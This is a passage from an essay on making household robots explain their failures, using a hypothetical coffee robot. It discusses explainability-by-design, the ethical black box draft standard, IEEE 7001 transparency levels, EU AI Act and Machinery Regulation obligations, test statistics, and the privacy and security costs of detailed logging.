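*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a specification. In its method, experts in the field first list the explanations that a system must give, with the minimum content and a sample text for each. From the sample for a refused credit card, the applicant learns that an automated scoring system used her application and a score from a credit agency. A data engineer then models the records that connect a decision to its inputs, writes queries to retrieve them, turns the sample texts into templates, and sets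 up a service that fills in the templates. Finally, the people who asked for the explanations check them.

The records form a provenance graph, which links each output to the data it came from and to the person or program responsible. In the coffee robot, the command to return to the living room would link to the object list the planner used, and that list would link to the camera image the detector processed. An ordinary recording of the robot's messages lacks these links, so an engineer has to guess which list the planner acted on.

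Huynh and colleagues tried the method on simulated decisions about credit cards and school places. The school version needed 12 sentences and took an estimated 3.2 person-days, or about two hours per sentence. The estimate excludes writing the requirements, checking the explanations with users and connecting the service to a working application. The engineers had also co-written the paper and knew the method well. Applying the method to a robot would presumably take longer, because a robot's records come from many modules running at different speeds.

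### What a builder can add late

Luckcuck and colleagues argue that explainability, like safety, has to be designed into a system rather than added afterwards. HEXAR looks like a counterexample, since its explainers nearly always identified the right cause without any changes to the robot's decision-making.

Explainability-by-design and attached explainers are more similar than they sound. The service that Huynh and colleagues built is an attached explainer. It runs beside the application, reads its logs, and can support new explanations without any change to the application. Love and colleagues suggest explainability-by-design as one way to work out which explainers a robot needs and what information they should receive. The method counts as "by design" because somebody chooses in advance what to record, regardless of where the explainer runs.

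A company can improve the wording of its robot's answers at any time, even for past errands, as long as the log contains the necessary information. A software update can add missing records to the log, but only for future errands. If the detector discarded its low scores last Tuesday, an engineer can recover them only by running the same version of the detector on the same image, and only if somebody kept both. Updating the log won't help if the robot never makes the decision as a separate step. A policy that goes straight from images to motion may have no separate step for deciding that there is no mug, and adding one means retraining or rebuilding the policy. So Luckcuck and colleagues are right about the structure of decisions and about past records, but the explainers themselves can be added later.

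Planning ahead doesn't identify all the data that explanations will need. Huynh and colleagues revised their work 13 times, sometimes because an explanation needed data that the records did not contain. Love and colleagues recommend that robots continuously log key events in sensing, movement and decision-making, since these may reveal causes that nobody foresaw. A builder should probably both plan ahead and log continuously.

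### From a question to a tested answer

Designers first need to find out who will want explanations and what they will ask. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend consulting representative samples of everyone who will depend on the explanations. In earlier work, they showed 16 stakeholders scenarios from nuclear sites and asked what they would want to know. The maker of a home robot could show owners, visitors and repair engineers a robot returning with an empty gripper and write down their questions.

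Each question then needs a list of records. If R(q) is the set of records that a faithful answer to question q depends on, and L is everything in the robot's log, the builder has to make sure that

R(q) ⊆ L

which means that every record in R(q) is also in L. For "Why didn't you bring the coffee?", R(q) includes the request, the object list that the planner used, the rule it applied and the result of each skill. A full log doesn't guarantee a true answer, but a gap in it invites guessing.

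The builder assigns each record to the module that produces the information. For example, the planner should report the rule it applied, because any other program would have to infer the rule from the robot's behaviour. The assignment also determines which team has to act when a record is empty.

The records need a common clock. Suppose the detector stamps its list 8:03:00 and the planner stamps its order to return 8:03:04. If the detector's clock is six seconds slow, the list appeared at 8:03:06, after the order, and cannot have caused it. Two timestamps establish which event came first only if they differ by more than the clocks might. Provenance links also help, because an order that carries the number of the list it used identifies that list even if the clocks disagree.

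Next, the builder decides how the robot should answer. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022) lists the main choices, which are whether explanations should be fixed or interactive, technical or casual, given before or after the event, and spoken or shown. It recommends testing these options on prototypes first. Luckcuck and colleagues add that a robot should give less detail in an emergency, when a long answer could use up the time needed to prevent harm.

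To test the answers, engineers have to cause failures themselves, so that they know the right answer. They can put a black mug on a black counter, shut the kitchen door or leave the charger plugged in, and then ask the robot why it came back. An answer passes if it names the cause they planted and adds nothing false. If the robot answers wrongly with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

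(1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that answers wrongly 5 percent of the time has a less than 5 percent chance of passing 59 tests in a row. If a robot passes all 59, its builder can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that it answers wrongly less than 5 percent of the time in situations like those tested. To claim less than 1 percent with the same confidence, the robot would need to pass 299 tests without a failure. Engineers should also edit the record that the answer cites and rerun the decision, to check that the decision depended on that record.

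All of this goes out of date when the manufacturer updates a model. A new detector may miss different mugs, and the names engineers gave to a policy's internal features may no longer fit. The manufacturer has to repeat the tests after each update. It also has to keep the old version, because an engineer can rerun last month's errand only on the model that carried it out.

### A flight recorder for robots

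In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a version that would record the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, the component that does its ethical reasoning. An investigator could then find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

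*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard. The recorder receives data from the robot and sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Most of the others contain operational data, such as the commanded and actual position of each motor, sensor readings, camera images, sound, the user's commands and the robot's replies. Every record includes the recorder's time, and the operational records also include the robot's time, so any difference between the two clocks is visible. Another field holds the robot's decision and the reason for it. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left and stores decision code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected". When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

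The draft has two weaknesses. Almost every field about the robot's operation is optional, including the decision and its reason, so a recorder could conform while storing little more than the time. Each record also ends in a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because a person who altered a record could compute a new checksum to match. To detect tampering, an investigator would want a digital signature as well.

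The draft does not discuss VLAs, but most of its fields would suit one. For the coffee errand, the recorder could store the instruction, the camera images, the joint positions the policy commanded and the positions the arm reached. But the suggested sampling rates are far too low, at once every two seconds for motors and once every ten seconds or less often for cameras. π0.5 sends out 50 targets a second, so the recorder would keep only one in a hundred. A four-minute errand would leave at most 24 pictures, and the arm could pass over the mug between two of them.

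In the decision field, a builder could store the subtask that π0.5 writes, such as "go to the living room". The reason field is harder to fill. A reasoning trace would fit there, but it may not have influenced the motion, so recording it as the reason could mislead an investigator. Under the draft, builders are to leave the text empty if there is no reason, and for most VLAs that is the accurate entry. They could store the trace in one of the fields that the draft leaves for manufacturers to define, labelled as text that the model wrote before acting.

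A more useful recorder for a VLA would store everything needed to run the policy again: every image it processed, the joint readings, the instruction, the model version and the random numbers used to start generating each motion. If the software repeats its calculations exactly, an engineer can then recompute the activations instead of storing them, and test whether changes such as recolouring the mug in the images alter what the robot does. The owner would still not get an explanation on the evening of the errand, but engineers would have the evidence to look for one later.

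The recorder could also supply data for the robot's own explanations, but Winfield, van Maris and colleagues point out that this would send data back to the robot, which would break their own rule. A builder can avoid this by giving the explainer a separate copy of the log.

### Levels from 0 to 5

The IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has a standard for transparency, IEEE 7001-2021. It came out in March 2022 and is free to read, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains the need for it by citing accidents involving driverless cars, whose recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

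Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that preceded the published text. It names five groups to whom a system should be transparent: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The paper gives these shortened versions of two of the scales, for robots:

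| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of the manual | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs, with dates and times |
| 3 | A function that answers "Why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry standard format that includes high-level decisions |
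| 4 | A function that answers "What would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For each group and level, an assessor checks whether the robot demonstrably has the required property. Each answer is yes or no, and the result is a list of levels with the evidence for each. A fictional robot teddy bear in the paper gets levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual and an online visual guide. It gets level 2 for investigators because it has a data log, and level 1 for the public because it announces itself as a robot when it wakes up.

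A manufacturer can also draw up the list before building anything. The paper describes a hypothetical company that plans a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and sets level 3 for investigators. The company has to say why it doesn't aim for level 4. Its reason is that the machine has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn, which the maker of the coffee robot could not say about its own machine.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a good manual might be enough. According to the paper, a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and a manufacturer should publish the whole list. The levels also don't specify how often an answer must be right. The draft defines transparency as honest information about causes, which ought to exclude invented answers. But a robot could have a working why-function, like the single language model compared with HEXAR, and still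 often give false answers. A builder who adopts the standard would need to add tests with planted causes.

With a good recorder, a robot run by a VLA could reach level 2 for investigators, and perhaps level 3 if its written subtasks count as high-level decisions. It would not get to level 4, which requires reasons.

### What EU law requires

Manufacturers can ignore both of these documents, as well as ISO 13482, a safety standard for mobile servant robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that the standard covers hazards such as incorrect autonomous decisions, but not ethical hazards. In the European Union, however, two laws bind manufacturers, and lawmakers changed the relation between them in 2026.

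The AI Act imposes its main duties on high-risk systems, which originally included many AI components that perform a safety function in a regulated product. Such a system must automatically record events throughout its lifetime and come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output. People must also be able to oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overriding it and stopping it. The Act addresses the instructions to "deployers". This term excludes anyone who uses a system privately, so it would cover a care home that bought the coffee robot but not the woman on the sofa.

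On 29 June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

For robots, the change in scope matters more than the delay. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt every regulated product that contains AI, from machinery to toys and medical devices, because each already has its own safety law. The amendments took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, explains that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI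 safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead, through a delegated act, a supplementary law that the Commission adopts itself. The piece gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, so for a time it will govern such machines without the new safeguards. Social Europe maintains that it contains no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the Act. This is fair for data governance and bias, but the regulation's safety annex has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year so that authorities can check whether the machine conforms. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate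 to its operators what it is going to do and why. These rules may not cover a policy whose training ended at the factory. They also concern safety and planned actions, so they would apply when a robot carries hot coffee past a child but wouldn't require it to explain why its gripper is empty.

The regulation also exempts many electrical household appliances, so the manufacturer of a coffee robot would first have to establish whether the robot is one of them.

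| Document | Status | What it asks for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, but no longer directly for machinery | Automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 in products |
| AI Act, contact with people | Binding | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding | Safe design, with records of safety decisions for self-evolving machines | January 2027 |
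| Delegated act on AI in machinery | Binding once adopted | AI safeguards for machinery, still to be settled | Due by August 2028 |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Levels of transparency for five groups | Published 2022 |
| Ethical black box | Voluntary draft | A standard format for recording a robot's operation | Published 2022 |

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A woman whose robot forgets her coffee has no such right, so she can count on a true answer only if the manufacturer promises more than the law requires.

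### A specification for the coffee robot

The table below gives an example of such a promise for a robot with a detector, a planner and a separate collision layer. The last column shows whether a robot run by a single end-to-end policy could supply the same record.

| Who asks | Question | Record | Module | Test | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Why did you come back without coffee? | The object list the planner used and the rule it applied | Planner | Plant a cause, such as a hidden mug, and check that the answer names it | Not yet |
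| Owner | What would you do if the pot were empty? | The result of a dry run with the motors off | Planner | Ask, then empty the pot and compare | In part |
| Visitor | Are you recording me? | Which cameras are on and where the images go | Recorder | Compare the answer with the robot's network traffic | Yes |
| Repair engineer | Did you register the mug at all? | Rejected objects with their scores, and the image | Detector | Show it mugs with known scores just below and far below the threshold | Not yet |
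| Repair engineer | What stopped the wheels? | The source of each command that reached the motors | Motor controller | Step in front of the robot and check that the log names the collision layer | Yes |
| Accident investigator | What happened in the minute before the spill? | Images, commands and joint positions on one clock | Recorder | Stage a spill with cold water and compare the log with an outside camera | Yes |
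| Accident investigator | Why did you carry hot coffee into the hallway? | What the planner believed about the hallway, and the rule it checked | Planner | Change the stored belief and rerun the decision | Not yet |
| Safety certifier | Can you ever choose to carry hot coffee when you believe a child is there? | The full set of plans and possible perceptions | Planner | Run a model checker, and measure separately how often the detector misses a child | Not yet |

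The rows marked "Not yet" concern what the robot believed or which rule it followed, and an end-to-end policy doesn't store either in a form that anyone can look up. A program such as MIND might partly answer the engineer's question about the mug, but its diagnoses are not yet reliable. The dry run is marked "In part" because an engineer can show the policy an altered image and see how the arm would start to move, but she could not rely on this to predict a whole errand.

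The builder of such a robot can still fill half the table and publish it with the gaps visible. Winfield, Booth and colleagues think systems that learn are worth assessing because the assessment exposes where they fall short. The builder could also close one gap without changing the policy, by adding a child detector and a written rule that stops the robot whenever it is carrying something hot and detects a child. A certifier could check the rule, and it would explain every stop it caused, though not why the policy sent the robot toward the hallway.

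### What the records cost

A recorder good enough to show a missed mug also records the household. In the draft standard's example, a camera image takes up 307,200 bytes. If the coffee robot has three cameras, stores one image a second from each and works two hours a day, it collects

3 × 7,200 × 307,200 bytes ≈ 6.6 gigabytes

a day, and fills a 64-gigabyte memory in under ten days. Storage at that scale is cheap. The greater cost is that the images show children, visitors and whatever is lying on the kitchen table.

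The imaginary hospital vacuum cleaner avoids the problem by logging no personal data, but the coffee robot can't. If it blurs people before storing an image, it may remove the child who was the reason it turned back. It could keep images only from errands that failed, but a robot that overlooks a mug doesn't register a failure. A workable compromise might be to store everything on the robot, encrypted, and overwrite it after a few days. If somebody asked a question before then, the robot would keep the images from that errand. An owner who waited two weeks to ask would get a poorer answer because the images would be gone.

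Explanations can also reveal private information. "The pot was empty because the owner's son drank the coffee at two in the morning" may be true and faithful, but the robot shouldn't tell a guest that. The specification must therefore define who may ask each question as well as what the answer should contain.

Disclosure can also help competitors copy a system, as Felzmann and colleagues acknowledge. But few of the people in the table need the policy's weights or training data. The owner needs an answer about one errand, and an investigator can examine the rest under a duty of confidence. *Transparency as design publicity* argues that a company can justify an opaque system to the public by publishing its design: what the system is meant to achieve, how the designers made that aim measurable, how well the system performs, and whether they apply it consistently. A robot maker could publish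 its success rates by mug colour without revealing how the network works. This would help the public judge whether selling the robot was reasonable, but it wouldn't tell the owner what went wrong on Tuesday.

Disclosure can also help an attacker. Felzmann and colleagues mention people who would game or sabotage a system, and Winfield, Booth and colleagues observe that secrecy is often the first line of defence in security. The riskiest feature in the table may be the ability to answer "What would you do if …?" If a home robot answers such questions for anybody, a burglar at the door can ask what it does when a stranger claims to be the plumber, and try different stories until he finds one that would work, without setting off an alarm. The builder could restrict these questions to people the robot recognises as members of the household and have it log every question it refuses.
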